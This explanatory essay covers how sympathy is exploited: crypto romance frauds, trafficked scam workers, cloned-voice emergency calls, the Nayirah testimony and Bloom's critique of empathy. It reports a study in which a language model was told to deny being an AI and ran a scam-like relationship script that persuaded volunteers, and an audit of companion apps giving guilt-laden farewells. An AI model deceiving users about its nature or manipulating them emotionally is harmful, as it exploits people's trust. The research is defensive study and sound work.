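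The last stage is often a recovery fraud, in which someone posing as a lawyer or official offers to get the money back for a fee. It exploits both the victim's fear that the money is gone for good and the hope of getting it back. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the FBI received more than 10,500 complaints about recovery fraud in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion. That averages over $130,000 per complaint, though the total may include money lost in the original frauds. Sometimes the same gang commits both frauds. Protos' *FBI helps smash crypto scam targeting Russian speakers in Brooklyn* describes a group that showed victims fake gains, demanded more money to unlock their accounts, and later offered to recover what it had stolen.

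### Why victims keep paying

Victims who have begun to doubt the story can still have what looks like a good reason to pay. Suppose a victim's screen shows a balance of $100,000 and the platform demands a $10,000 tax before releasing it. If there is a 10% chance that the balance is real, the payment breaks even on average. If the fraudsters change the balance to $500,000, a 2% chance is enough. Because they can display any balance they like, they can keep a payment looking worthwhile even as the victim's doubts grow.

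The account balance is part of the fraudster's story, so if the story is false, the balance does not exist. Victims can mistake it for something separate because the account looks like any online bank's, they have watched the balance rise for weeks, and they may have withdrawn real money from it. In TribLive's *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes*, the FBI official James Barnacle calls such an account "a dummy account".

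Victims of the crisis version have no on-screen balance to lose, but they still give something up if they refuse to pay. If Anne had decided that the patient was a fraud, she would have lost the man she loved and had to accept that everything she had already sent him was wasted. Every payment made that conclusion more painful. Continuing to believe him meant paying again, but it let her put off both losses. She also said that each time she doubted "Pitt", he managed to reassure her.

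Accounts like hers are given in hindsight, which can make warning signs seem more obvious than they were. The FBI has somewhat better evidence because it has contacted victims during the fraud. It started Operation Level Up with the US Secret Service in January 2024 to find and warn people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud. According to Nextgov's *FBI notified over 4,300 victims of ‘pig butchering’ crypto scams* (2025), investigators combine victims' reports with the public ledger of cryptocurrency transfers, and trained agents call or email the people they identify.

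By 30 June 2025, agents had notified 6,475 people, 77% of whom did not know they were being defrauded, according to Justice Department figures reported by the law firm Orrick (2025). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts the total at more than 8,000. In 2025, agents notified 3,780 victims, 78% of them unaware of the fraud, and referred 38 to a specialist for suicide intervention. One victim was about to cash out $750,000 from his retirement account, and another was about to sell her house to invest $500,000. By April 2026, agents had notified almost 9,000 people.

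These figures make it hard to argue that most victims secretly know what is happening and keep paying out of shame. But they describe only people investigators could trace, and some of them may have been too embarrassed to admit their suspicions to an agent. Fox 26 Houston's *Operation Level Up* also notes that victims don't always stop dealing with the scammers once they know about the fraud.

Victims also have reason to distrust an unexpected call from the FBI, because recovery fraudsters impersonate officials, and some have posed as staff of the FBI's complaint centre. A careful victim should hang up, look up the bureau's number and call back.

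The FBI estimates that the warnings in 2025 saved victims about $226 million, or roughly $60,000 each. This figure is much less certain than the number of calls, because nobody can know how much the victims would otherwise have sent. If the estimate is right, the operation prevented losses equal to about 3% of what Americans reported losing to this type of fraud that year.

### What the reported losses include

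The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded $929 million in losses to "confidence/romance" fraud in 2025 and $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud. The romance losses came from 23,159 complaints, an average of about $40,000 each. Reported romance losses rose 38% from the previous year, and complaints rose 29%.

The investment total is almost eight times the romance total, but that doesn't mean fake investments cost victims eight times as much as fake relationships. The FBI assigns each complaint to only one type of crime. If a scammer posing as a girlfriend persuades a man to buy cryptocurrency on a fake platform, his whole loss is counted under either romance or investment. The investment total also includes people who answered an advertisement or joined an online trading group and never thought they were in a relationship. The romance total includes calls from people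 posing as a grandchild in trouble, along with any other scheme that preys on a victim's "heartstrings". The cost of pig-butchering therefore can't be calculated from these categories.

Complaint data also leave out victims who never report. *New FBI Report*, from AARP, an American organisation for older people, says the reported figures are probably only a fraction of the true toll. Shame is an obvious reason for victims who believed they were in love to stay silent. Some of the annual increase could therefore come from victims becoming more willing to report, though that probably does not explain all of it.

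### The compounds

The person writing the messages is often a victim too. Criminal groups, many of them based in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, run scams from guarded compounds where traffickers hold workers by force. Some compounds are purpose-built and others are converted casinos or apartment blocks. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites in those three countries and the Philippines.

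Of the 145 people interviewed, 115 had been ordinary scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. The survivors described quotas and violence against those who missed them. Managers also charged workers inflated prices for basic amenities, which left them with debts they could not pay off. One worker was billed for "breathing seaside air". The researchers found many of the interviewees through charities that help survivors, so the interviews do not show what share of all scammers work under duress. They do show that duress is common enough for compounds to organise their training and discipline around it.

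A pig-butchering victim may therefore be writing to someone in real danger, though not the danger described in the script. The worker might feel sorry for the victim but carry on because of what will happen if they stop. Appealing to the worker's conscience is unlikely to achieve much when a manager is enforcing the quota.

Governments did more against the compounds in 2025 and 2026. In February 2025, Thailand cut electricity, fuel and internet to parts of Myanmar near the Thai border, and in the following weeks more than 7,000 people left compounds around the town of Myawaddy. That October, American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, with running forced-labour scam compounds, and moved to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin. Cambodia arrested him in January 2026 and sent him to China. The US government also set up a Scam Center Strike Force,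 which pursues the leaders of the Southeast Asian compounds and the American internet services the compounds rely on.

In April 2026, police in Dubai arrested 275 people and police in Thailand arrested one more, in an operation with the FBI and China's Ministry of Public Security that closed at least nine scam centres. An IRS release describes the cooperation as unprecedented, and joint work between American and Chinese police is unusual. Meta told Fox News that in 2025 it shut down 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres.

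*Inside Operation Blackout* (DiMella, 2026) reports FBI director Kash Patel's claim that another operation has seized roughly $17 billion tied to the compounds. That is more than twice the cryptocurrency investment losses Americans reported in 2025, but seizing the money does not return it to victims. It is also unclear whether the raids reduce fraud or move it elsewhere. A company that needs little more than phones, scripts and captive workers can reopen in another town. It could also replace the workers with software and no longer need a building that police could raid.

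### Language models as romance scammers

Scam companies already use language models. Gressel and colleagues asked about AI in 34 of their interviews, from late 2024 into 2025, and all 34 people said that they or their colleagues used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply, or had it translate their drafts and polish the tone. Some companies were testing ways for one worker to hold several conversations at once. But nobody described a model running the whole relationship alone, and the main obstacle was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than the models.

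Victims rarely know about any of this. In 2025 people reported only about $19 million in romance-scam losses likely connected to AI, roughly 2% of the romance-scam total. If the interviews are at all representative, the true share is far higher. Victims can report only what they noticed, and a well-written message contains little evidence of who or what wrote it.

To test whether a model could do the work by itself, Gressel and colleagues told volunteers that they were studying how people form relationships online and would introduce them to two partners. One partner was a person and the other, unknown to the volunteers, was a language model. The volunteers chatted with each partner on WhatsApp, in text only, for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. All the conversations stayed platonic.

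The human and AI partners both followed a seven-day plan that the researchers had adapted from scammers' playbooks. The human partners had six hours of training. The AI partner used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with OpenAI's GPT-4o for summaries and as a backup. Extra software made its messages look human by breaking long replies into short bursts, adding typing errors and delays, and sometimes restarting a conversation that had gone quiet. The researchers also instructed the model to deny being an AI.

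On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake trading platform of a real scam. The model persuaded 46% of the volunteers and the human partners persuaded 18%. The volunteers also reported more emotional trust in the model and felt more connected to it. The difference in how reliable they found their partners was too small to rule out chance.

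The finding about compliance is weaker than the finding about trust. With 22 people, the installation percentages correspond to ten who installed the model's app and four who installed the human's. Each volunteer received both requests, and by the usual exact test for paired choices, the difference is statistically significant only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the model's. The human partners also recommended a puzzle app while the model recommended a productivity app, and some volunteers may have wanted one more than the other.

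The human partners were also weak competition for the model. They were university staff who chatted as part of their ordinary duties, whereas a real scammer may have months of practice and a violent manager. The researchers told the volunteers to keep talking, while a real target can ignore the first message. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. The experiment shows that a model could keep up a false friendship for a week and that people liked it, but not that a model would steal more money than a professional scammer.

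The volunteers' comments suggest why they preferred the model. One called it "a very good listener" and said it made him feel heard. Volunteers sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and one described the exchange as almost addictive. The model won people over without a sad story, by giving them attention, which it can do at any hour without getting bored. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the model instead gave people facts, and it raised more money than professional canvassers did.

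A few volunteers suspected that they were talking to an AI but accepted an excuse. When the model forgot someone's name, for example, it apologised for being forgetful. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since the same slips had not put them off at the time. Knowing that one of the two partners was an AI also made the task far easier than it would be for someone with no reason to suspect it.

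The available safeguards didn't help. The researchers gave the same instructions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked each model five direct questions, such as whether it was a bot, 20 times. No model disclosed that it was an AI. Companies have since replaced all three models, and newer ones may behave differently. The researchers also tested three commercial content filters on 250 invented romance-scam conversations, which covered the relationship but stopped before any request for money. None of the filters correctly identified any of the conversations. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of them, but for the wrong reasons, such as classing affectionate teasing as harassment.

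A filter that examines one message at a time would probably struggle to detect these scams, because a scammer's kind message can be word for word the same as a friend's. Gressel and colleagues propose software that tracks a whole conversation for patterns such as sudden intimacy followed by talk of investments. This might catch more fraud, but a company would have to read people's private conversations, and the software could flag real couples who fall in love quickly and discuss money.

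### Companion apps and guilt

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai openly sell relationships with an AI. Users know they are talking to software, and many enjoy it. But the companies that make these apps earn more when people stay longer, which gives them a reason to make leaving difficult.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user in short conversations on six apps and end each one with a farewell. They collected 200 replies per app and sorted the manipulative ones into six kinds. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon or implied that the companion would suffer if abandoned. Others pressed the user with questions, hinted at something interesting the user would miss, or ignored the goodbye. On five of the apps, more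 than a third of the replies on average used one of these tactics. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never used them, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

The audit cannot show whether the companies intended this. A developer might have written guilt-inducing replies into the app's instructions, or training that rewarded long conversations might have produced them unintentionally. A model playing a devoted companion may also be reproducing the sadness that people tend to express when they write about parting.

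The researchers then tested the tactics on about 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells produced up to 14 times as much activity after the goodbye as neutral ones. Yet people stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, and they did not enjoy the conversation more. Some of the extra messages came from users arguing with the chatbot about whether they could leave. Clingy or coercive replies were the most likely to make people feel manipulated and say they would quit the app.

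This is weak evidence that guilt itself keeps people talking. The participants had only just met the chatbot and had little reason to care whether it felt abandoned. Someone who has confided in the same companion every night for a year might respond very differently, which an experiment with new users could not detect. Such a user may know that the companion is software and still feel cruel for leaving. Anne's relationship with "Pitt" ended when she learned the truth about him, because her concern depended on his being real. Companion apps don't hide that they are software, so a user who feels guilty about leaving cannot get rid of the feeling just by checking the facts.

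## Emergency calls in a relative's cloned voice

In a family emergency scam, the caller poses as a relative in trouble, or as someone acting for that relative, and demands money at once. The most familiar version is the grandparent scam, in which the caller says a grandchild has crashed a car and needs bail. The caller exploits the love the victim already feels for a real person, so the fraud can be over in an afternoon, whereas a romance scammer has to spend weeks making the victim love an invented one. Callers can now also imitate the relative with a voice clone, which is synthetic speech made from a recording of that person's voice.

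### The call to Jennifer DeStefano

On the afternoon of 20 January 2023, Jennifer DeStefano was at her younger daughter's dance studio in Scottsdale, Arizona, when she got a call from an unknown number. Her 15-year-old daughter Brie was out of town for a ski race. DeStefano nearly ignored the call, but according to Courthouse News she answered on the last ring because unknown calls can come from a hospital or a doctor. That June, she described what followed at the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023).

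DeStefano heard Brie sobbing that she had "messed up", and assumed there had been a skiing accident. A man's voice told the girl to lie down and put her head back, which still fitted an accident. Then the girl cried that "bad men" had her and begged for help. The man came on the line and said that if DeStefano called anyone, including the police, he would drug the girl, assault her and leave her in Mexico, CBN News reported.

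The caller demanded $1 million, then came down to $50,000 when DeStefano said she could not pay. When she asked how to wire the money, he refused because the police could trace a transfer, and said his men would pick her up in a van, with a bag over her head and the cash in her hands.

By then DeStefano had disobeyed the order to tell nobody. She had run into the studio, muted the phone and screamed for help. Another mother called 911 and told her that the operator knew of scams in which callers used AI to copy a voice. DeStefano didn't take this in, because she was certain she had heard her own child. Meanwhile someone reached her husband, who found Brie safe with him before DeStefano had paid anything.

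### The evidence for cloning

News reports usually state as fact that the callers cloned Brie's voice. On Your Side's *Scottsdale mom testifies about ‘terrorizing’ AI scam* does so, but its evidence is DeStefano's own certainty ("It was 100% her"). The 911 operator had not heard the call and was describing a type of fraud. The Daily Wire's *Mom Tells Senate Terrifying Story Of Ransom Plot Using AI* adds that Brie had no public social media accounts but had given interviews for school and sports. A recording may therefore have been available, which makes cloning possible but does not prove it.

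The evidence is better for a different call, because the person who cloned the voice and the tool he used are both known. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) describes the automated message in President Biden's voice that told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in January 2024. Paul Carpenter, a magician, made it for $150 with software from ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning for as little as $5 a month.

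An actor could have produced the voice DeStefano heard. In 2017, years before cloning was cheap, the FBI described "virtual kidnappings" in which callers, many of them in Mexican prisons, phoned strangers and let them hear a young woman screaming for help. Frightened parents often called out their child's name, which the caller then used. Sobbing also hides much of what makes a voice distinctive. DeStefano's testimony is good evidence of how such a call affects a parent, but not of how the callers made the voice.

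### How a grandparent ring divides the work

In March 2025, federal prosecutors in Vermont charged 25 Canadians with running a grandparent scam from call centres in and around Montreal. They alleged that the group took more than $21 million from older people in over forty US states between 2021 and 2024.

According to the charges, one caller played a grandchild whom the police had arrested after a car crash. Another played the grandchild's lawyer, named the bail amount and claimed that a court gag order barred the grandparent from discussing the arrest with anyone. Someone posing as a bail bondsman then came to the house for the cash, and others moved it to Canada, sometimes as cryptocurrency. Managers ran the call centres. In similar cases, prosecutors call the caller who plays the grandchild an "opener" and the one who plays the lawyer a "closer".

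Splitting the parts between two callers makes a poor imitation much less risky. The first caller has to sound like the grandchild for only a few seconds, and tears or a supposedly broken nose can explain a strange voice. The victim has never heard the lawyer before, so has no voice to compare his with. Most of the persuasion therefore needs no imitation. The alleged scheme began before cheap cloning was widely available, and rings were already making millions without it. Cloning improves the grandchild's part of the call, where a victim was most likely to notice a mistake.

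### Why a parent with doubts might still pay

The arithmetic from the railway platform helps explain this. Suppose a mother values her daughter's safe return at $5 million and the caller wants $50,000. Paying is then worthwhile if the chance that the call is genuine is above 50,000/5,050,000, or about 1%. If her only choices are to pay or refuse, she has good reason to pay even when she is 95% sure that the call is fake.

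The cloned voice is false proof of identity, and on these numbers it only has to be good enough to stop her from dismissing the call outright. For the same reason, a general warning to be sceptical may achieve little. It might lower her confidence that the call is genuine from 50% to 5%, which is still well above the threshold.

Checking the story would expose the scam, so the caller has to prevent it. A deadline leaves no time to check. The kidnapper's threat makes calling the police seem likely to get the girl killed, and the lawyer's gag order makes calling an uncle seem illegal. Secrecy also keeps out people who are not frightened. The mother who called 911 learned within minutes that this might be a scam, but DeStefano, who was listening to the sobbing, could not absorb it. Fear tends to narrow attention to the threat, and the caller kept talking to her. As in a romance scam, breaking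 off contact would not have ended her distress.

Speed makes these calls effective but also fragile, and they usually fail as soon as anyone reaches the real relative. The Brad Pitt deception survived Anne's doubts for more than a year because the fraudsters could keep sending her new pictures and stories.

### How well listeners recognise a clone

In a paper published in *Scientific Reports* in March 2025, Barrington and colleagues used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 American speakers from short recordings. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking. The median listener answered "same" for 100% of the pairs in which both clips were real and came from one person, and for 83% of the pairs in which one clip was real and the other was that person's clone. For real clips of two different people whom the researchers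 had matched for similar voices, the median was 11%.

In the other experiment, 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They recognised 60.8% of the clones, where guessing would give 50%. They also called about a third of the real voices fake, so people who relied on their ear to screen calls would hang up on many real relatives.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found in two tests that listeners could barely tell cloned voices from real ones. They made each clone from about four minutes of a person's speech, then played 50 British listeners 40 clones and 40 real voices, each reading one sentence. The listeners called 58% of the clones human, against 62% of the real voices. When the researchers repeated the test with another 50 people and added some voices that were more obviously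 artificial, the figures rose to 70% and 72%. The researchers had wondered whether clones might sound more human than real voices, as some AI-generated faces look more real than photographs, but they found no such effect overall.

The two papers' results may differ because of the recordings. Lavan and colleagues gave the software more speech to copy, and they removed breaths, background noise and hesitations from every clip. Listeners in the American experiments often mentioned breathing and background noise as clues, though noise did not help them. Practice probably explains little of the difference. Nautilus reports that in an earlier study of fake speech, hearing examples beforehand improved detection by less than 4%, and replaying the clips did not help.

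Neither team tested parents listening to their own children. Parents know those voices far better than a volunteer knows a stranger's, which should help them. But the volunteers were calm and paying close attention, and when they judged whether a voice was real, they knew that some were fake. The cloned recordings were also of sentences read aloud, with no sobbing. Some of these differences could make a clone easier to detect in a real call and others could make it harder, so the percentages can't be applied to a call like DeStefano's.

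Barrington and colleagues found that listeners judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately, and suggested that people ask a suspicious caller open-ended questions. A follow-up with 30 listeners had similar results but was too small to separate the effects of length and unscripted speech. The advice also depends on the "grandchild" staying on the line, but the scammer playing that role hands the call to a supposed lawyer within seconds.

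Both teams tested software from 2024, and today's clones are probably harder to detect. PsyPost describes another experiment, which measured how well people understand cloned voices in background noise. Listeners understood the clones better than the real voices, by 13 percentage points, and older volunteers showed the same advantage. The experiment did not test deception, but it suggests that a noisy phone line would not necessarily make a clone's story harder to follow.

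### The reported losses

In 2025 the FBI began marking complaints that mention AI. It counted 22,364, with losses of about $893 million, roughly 4% of all losses reported to its complaint centre that year. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of this. The FBI put losses from "distress" scams, in which callers imitate a loved one in trouble, at just over $5 million.

All these figures are rough. The AI label means only that the complaint mentions AI, so the count includes people who wrongly suspected a clone and leaves out people who were fooled by one and never suspected it. It is unclear whether the $5 million covers all distress calls or only those in which the victim suspected AI. Either way, it is surely too low, because the Montreal ring alone took an average of about $7 million a year if the Vermont charges are right.

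The data do not support the claim that cloned voices cost Americans billions. Government Technology's *The FBI Is Now Tracking AI Scams, and the Losses Are Huge* opens with a call from a loved one in trouble and puts the cost of such AI-powered scams at "billions", but its summary gives the figure as $893 million. Even if cloned voices had caused every AI-related loss outside investment fraud, those losses would total only $261 million.

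According to Quartz (2026), the Federal Trade Commission recorded $3.5 billion in losses to imposter scams in 2025, but that total covers much more than cloned voices, including scammers who posed as a bank, a company or a government office. About four in five of the people who reported an imposter scam lost nothing, and the median loss among the rest was $700.

### Defences that don't depend on recognising the voice

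The simplest defence is to hang up and call the relative on a number already saved in the phone. Fraudsters can fake the number shown on an incoming call, but this doesn't affect calls the victim makes. A thief could take over the relative's number by persuading the phone company to transfer it (a SIM swap), but the FBI received only 971 complaints about that in 2025. If the relative doesn't answer, the victim can try someone who may be with them. A parent who is afraid to hang up can ask another person to call, which is how DeStefano's family found Brie. Hers is a single case, and the argument for calling back rests mainly on how the fraud works. The argument is still strong, because a few minutes' delay will rarely matter to someone who really does need bail.

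A family can also agree on a code word, as the FBI advised in December 2024. This works however good the clone is, as long as the word has never appeared online and the person receiving the call asks for it without giving hints. The advice is sensible, but there is little evidence about how well families follow it. A grandfather may forget to ask, and a real grandchild who has just been in a crash may forget the word. A scammer can also claim to have forgotten it because of a concussion. A code word is therefore more useful as a reason to call back than as a final test. Asking for a photograph is a poor substitute, because the FBI warned in December 2025 that criminals were sending altered pictures as proof that they were holding someone.

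Banks can slow down a payment that the caller is trying to rush. In Britain, branch staff who suspect fraud can call the police to the counter under the Banking Protocol, and since October 2024 banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours. The banks' trade body credits the Protocol with stopping well over £100 million in fraud, but that figure counts payments that staff interrupted, and some of those customers might have changed their minds anyway. Callers also tell victims to say, if the bank asks, that the cash is for building work. A delay helps only if someone uses it to contact the relative, and banks can't intervene when a victim hands over cash kept at home.

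Companies that sell voice cloning could make misuse harder. Consumer Reports examined six free or cheap services and found that many did not ask customers to identify themselves or to read out a statement of consent in the voice they wanted to copy. Requiring that statement should stop a fraudster who has only a clip from, for example, a school sports interview, but the investigation does not show how much fraud such safeguards would prevent. Providers could also add inaudible watermarks for software on the receiving phone to detect, though Barrington and colleagues expect scammers to move to services without them. Rules for these companies would not affect callers who imitate a grandchild without software.

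## The Nayirah testimony and sympathy that turns into aggression

The frauds described so far harmed the people who felt sympathy, but accounts of suffering can also win support for violence, which mostly harms others. In the best-known modern example, a Kuwaiti girl told members of the US Congress in October 1990 that Iraqi soldiers had left babies to die. Three months later, Congress authorised the Gulf War.

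### The witness and the firm

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August. On 10 October a 15-year-old girl, introduced only as Nayirah, appeared before the Congressional Human Rights Caucus, an informal group of members of Congress whose witnesses did not take an oath. She said, in tears, that she had volunteered at the al-Adan hospital and had seen armed soldiers take babies out of incubators, carry off the incubators and leave the babies on the cold floor. In her written statement, she said 15 babies were in the room. Tom Lantos, the California Democrat who co-chaired the caucus, said her identity would stay secret to protect her family.

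Nayirah's father was Kuwait's ambassador to the United States and a member of its ruling family. John MacArthur, the journalist who later identified her, told Democracy Now! (2018) that the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton had selected her as a persuasive witness. The firm's client was Citizens for a Free Kuwait, which MERIP's *The News Industry* (1992) describes as a front for the ruling family. The media critic John Stauber said in a Democracy Now! debate (2003) that the firm eventually received well over $10 million. Hill & Knowlton filmed the hearing and sent footage to television stations, and parts of the testimony ran on national news that night.

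The incubator story was circulating before Nayirah testified. In early September, Kuwait's exiled health minister claimed that 22 premature babies had died when Iraqi soldiers looted hospitals. Kuwait's emir told President George H. W. Bush something similar at the end of that month. Bush repeated it on 9 October, the day before the hearing, but added that he didn't know how many of these tales could be authenticated. A week later he was telling audiences that soldiers had "unplugged the oxygen" to the incubators of 22 babies. Nayirah added an eyewitness account. Listeners could see her crying, but the babies she described had no names or faces, so the appeal owed little to the identifiable victim effect.

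### How the story fell apart

In December 1990 Amnesty International reported that over 300 premature babies had died after soldiers removed them from incubators. Journalists could not visit Kuwait freely, but some of the claims were implausible even without an investigation there. *Sifting for the Truth on Both Sides* (1991), a column in the Los Angeles Times, pointed out that a large Los Angeles hospital had 13 incubators, and that the highest estimate for Kuwait's main maternity hospital was 80. One of the hospitals in Amnesty's report was an orthopaedic hospital with no maternity ward. The doctor who was the source for the figure of 312 deaths had since disowned it and now spoke of burying 72 babies. He could not know whether they had been in incubators or why they had died. He also worked for the Kuwaiti government in exile.

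The column appeared on 17 January 1991, just after the bombing of Iraq began. In March, after Iraqi forces left, the ABC reporter John Martin found that premature babies had died because many nurses and doctors had fled. Doctors at al-Adan told the human rights group Middle East Watch that nobody had taken any incubators from their maternity ward. Amnesty retracted its claim. MacArthur revealed who Nayirah was in January 1992, and the Kuwaiti government then hired the firm Kroll to investigate. Nayirah told Kroll that she had stopped by the hospital for a few minutes and seen one baby outside an incubator, for no more than a moment.

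Lauri Fitz-Pegado, who managed the account at Hill & Knowlton, still defended the testimony in her 2003 debate with Stauber. She said that nobody had coached Nayirah, that she had listened to the girl alone for two and a half hours and believed her, and that Kroll had confirmed the girl was in Kuwait at the time. On the number of babies, she said even one would be too many. She may well have been sincere. But seeing a baby briefly outside an incubator is not evidence that soldiers killed it, and the difference between one baby and fifteen matters when the story is used to argue for war.

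Withholding the witness's name was reasonable, since a genuine witness with relatives in occupied Kuwait would also have asked for secrecy. But it also kept listeners from learning that she belonged to Kuwait's ruling family, which stood to regain the country. The caucus could have disclosed her close ties to the Kuwaiti government without naming her.

Iraqi soldiers did commit atrocities in Kuwait. Middle East Watch estimated they had killed 500 to 600 people, while the government in exile claimed 4,000 to 7,000. As with the cancer charities, real suffering made the falsehood easier to believe.

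### Whether it changed the vote

The Senate authorised war on 12 January 1991 by 52 votes to 47, so the resolution would have failed if three supporters had voted the other way. Six senators had cited the incubator story in speeches supporting the resolution, according to Democracy Now!, though others count seven. The speeches show that politicians found the story useful, but not that it changed anyone's mind, because a senator who had already decided to vote for war had every reason to quote the most shocking story available. Some critics go further and conclude that the testimony led the country to go to war, as the retired reporter Arthur Rowse did in a documentary.

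Evidence about the public is better, and it suggests the story had little effect. Hurst (2004), in *The Rhetorical Strategy of George H. W. Bush during the Persian Gulf Crisis*, counted 47 occasions on which Bush mentioned Iraqi human rights abuses, 28 of them between 18 October and 5 December. Over the same period, most polls showed no significant change in support for his policy. A lack of press coverage can't explain this, because newspapers and television repeated the incubator story constantly, and the main channels gave about 1% of their crisis coverage to opposition to the policy.

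Gallup did record a sharp change in opinion, but it came later. *Americans Believe U.S. Participation in Gulf War a Decade Ago Worthwhile* (Moore, 2001) reports that in mid-November, five weeks after the testimony, 51% of Americans opposed going to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and 37% were in favour. At the end of the month the UN Security Council authorised force, and Gallup then found 53% in favour and 40% against. In January, support was 62% when the question mentioned the UN and America's allies and 52% when it did not. International backing therefore seems to have moved more people than the testimony about dead babies did.

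This comparison is imperfect. Witnesses from the same campaign had also told the Security Council about incubators. The atrocity stories might also have stopped support from falling, though Hurst thinks nobody can prove or disprove this. Still, the record fits a Cato Institute review of public opinion on terrorism and war, which concluded that the public is hard to manipulate on issues this prominent. Nobody has comparable evidence about the senators, and the vote was so close that a small effect on a few of them would have been enough to change the result.

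### What false atrocities cost real victims

Governments used such stories long before 1990. In 1914 German troops killed thousands of Belgian and French civilians. British and French propaganda added stories of soldiers cutting off children's hands, for which investigators found no evidence. When the public learned in the 1920s how much of the propaganda was invented, many people began to doubt the true reports as well. In the 1940s some newspaper readers and officials dismissed early accounts of the Nazi death camps as more invented propaganda.

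Invented atrocities, like the false pleas on the railway platform, make true ones harder to believe. A government with a strong case might still be tempted to embellish it, because the government benefits immediately and most of the harm falls on future victims.

### Bloom's case against empathy

Paul Bloom extends his case against empathy, by which he means sharing other people's feelings, to decisions about war. He told Kirkpatrick (2016), in an interview for *Guernica*, that empathy "zooms you in on an individual". Before a war, people can picture the individuals the enemy has already hurt, so avenging or rescuing them is a vivid benefit. Nobody yet knows whom the war will kill, and many of them will be foreigners or conscripts, so their deaths remain a number. Bloom thinks that the suffering of innocent people can justify force, but he objects that empathy leads people to give the benefits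 of war too much weight relative to its harms.

Sympathy for real victims can also turn into aggression. Bloom's examples include Barack Obama, who drew attention to victims of chemical weapons when he wanted to bomb Syria, and Donald Trump, who spoke repeatedly of "Kate". Kate Steinle died in San Francisco in 2015 when an undocumented immigrant's gun went off, and a jury later acquitted the man of murder. Her family's grief was real, but her death is not evidence of how often immigrants kill people. A listener who treated it as evidence would need to compare crime rates to discover the mistake, because checking the story would not expose it.

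Bloom also tested this in an experiment with his graduate student Nick Stagnaro. They told people about an imaginary atrocity in the Middle East, in which attackers had kidnapped and tortured people, and asked how the American government should respond. The options ranged from doing nothing, through an embargo and airstrikes, to a full ground invasion. Participants also took a standard empathy test. Bloom says the more empathic people were, the more they wanted to retaliate.

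He gave the interviewer no sample size and no measure of how strong the relationship was, so the finding deserves limited weight. It is also a correlation, and people who score high on an empathy test may differ in other ways, such as reacting more strongly to upsetting stories of any kind. The available answers also didn't include medical care or asylum for the survivors, so someone who mainly wanted to help them could express concern only by choosing to hurt the attackers more.

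Bloom recommends replacing empathy with what he calls rational compassion, which means caring about people's welfare but using evidence and argument to decide how to help. He doubts that good intentions are enough, and thinks institutions need procedures to keep empathy from distorting decisions, much as orchestras reduced discrimination against women by having musicians audition behind a screen. A legislature might, for example, require someone independent to learn an anonymous witness's identity and check the account before members rely on it. This rule would have made it harder for Hill & Knowlton to use Nayirah's testimony, without requiring anyone to feel less sympathy for the babies.

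### Lynching and invented victims

As another example, Bloom writes that stories of Black men assaulting white women often sparked lynchings in the American South, and that tales of Jews preying on German children often motivated antisemitic attacks before the Holocaust. In *Against Lynching as a Case “Against Empathy”* (Blog of the APA, 2018), the philosopher Kathryn Norlock objects to the first claim. She argues that white mobs killed to terrify Black people and preserve white supremacy, and that concern for women was a pretext. The journalist Ida B. Wells documented lynchings in the 1890s and found hundreds in which nobody had alleged rape. Norlock also reports that 16% of people lynched between 1889 and 1929 had been accused of rape. Black men who ran successful businesses or tried to vote could also be targets.

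Norlock doubts that white Americans of the time felt much sympathy for women who had been raped. Bloom could answer that even if the organisers of a lynching cared nothing for the supposed victim, they used her story as a pretext because they expected it to bring out a crowd or keep the neighbours quiet. He also said only that such stories "often sparked" lynchings, so racism could still be the deeper cause.

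That reply is not enough to defend his argument. White mobs did not gather to avenge Black women whom white men had raped, so sympathy for rape victims cannot explain whom they killed. Their racism determined whose suffering they cared about and whom they blamed for it. Real sympathy for an alleged victim may then have made people angrier in some cases, but most of the killings did not involve an allegation of rape. Norlock thinks the remedy is more empathy, directed at the people whom mobs tortured. Bloom would probably reply that people fail to feel this empathy because they feel less for outsiders. Both could be right, since people can learn to listen to victims they would otherwise ignore, but few do so unprompted.

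### The hot sauce experiment

Bloom's *Atlantic* essay on the subject relied heavily on research by Anneke Buffone and Michael Poulin at the University at Buffalo. Buffone and Poulin (2014) argued in *Empathy, Target Distress, and Neurohormone Genes Interact to Predict Aggression for Others* that empathy can lead people to harm somebody who has done nothing wrong. This is a stronger claim than the familiar observation that people will fight someone who threatens a person they love.

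In their first study, 69 psychology students recalled a serious conflict from the past year between someone they cared about and another person. They rated how emotionally harmful the conflict had been for the person they cared about, and how compassionate, tender and so on they themselves had felt. They also reported whether they had confronted the other party physically, verbally or in some other way. The researchers counted these kinds of confrontation to give each student an aggression score from 0 to 3.

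The second study was an experiment with 162 participants. Each read a letter, supposedly from another student, who had just bought a car and had never been so short of money. The student was frightened about this in one version of the letter and untroubled in the other. The researchers told half the participants to imagine how the writer felt and the other half to read objectively. They then told all the participants that the writer would compete against a second student in a maths test for $20, and that the study was about how pain affects performance. The participants decided how much hot sauce the writer's rival would have to eat, up to three teaspoons.

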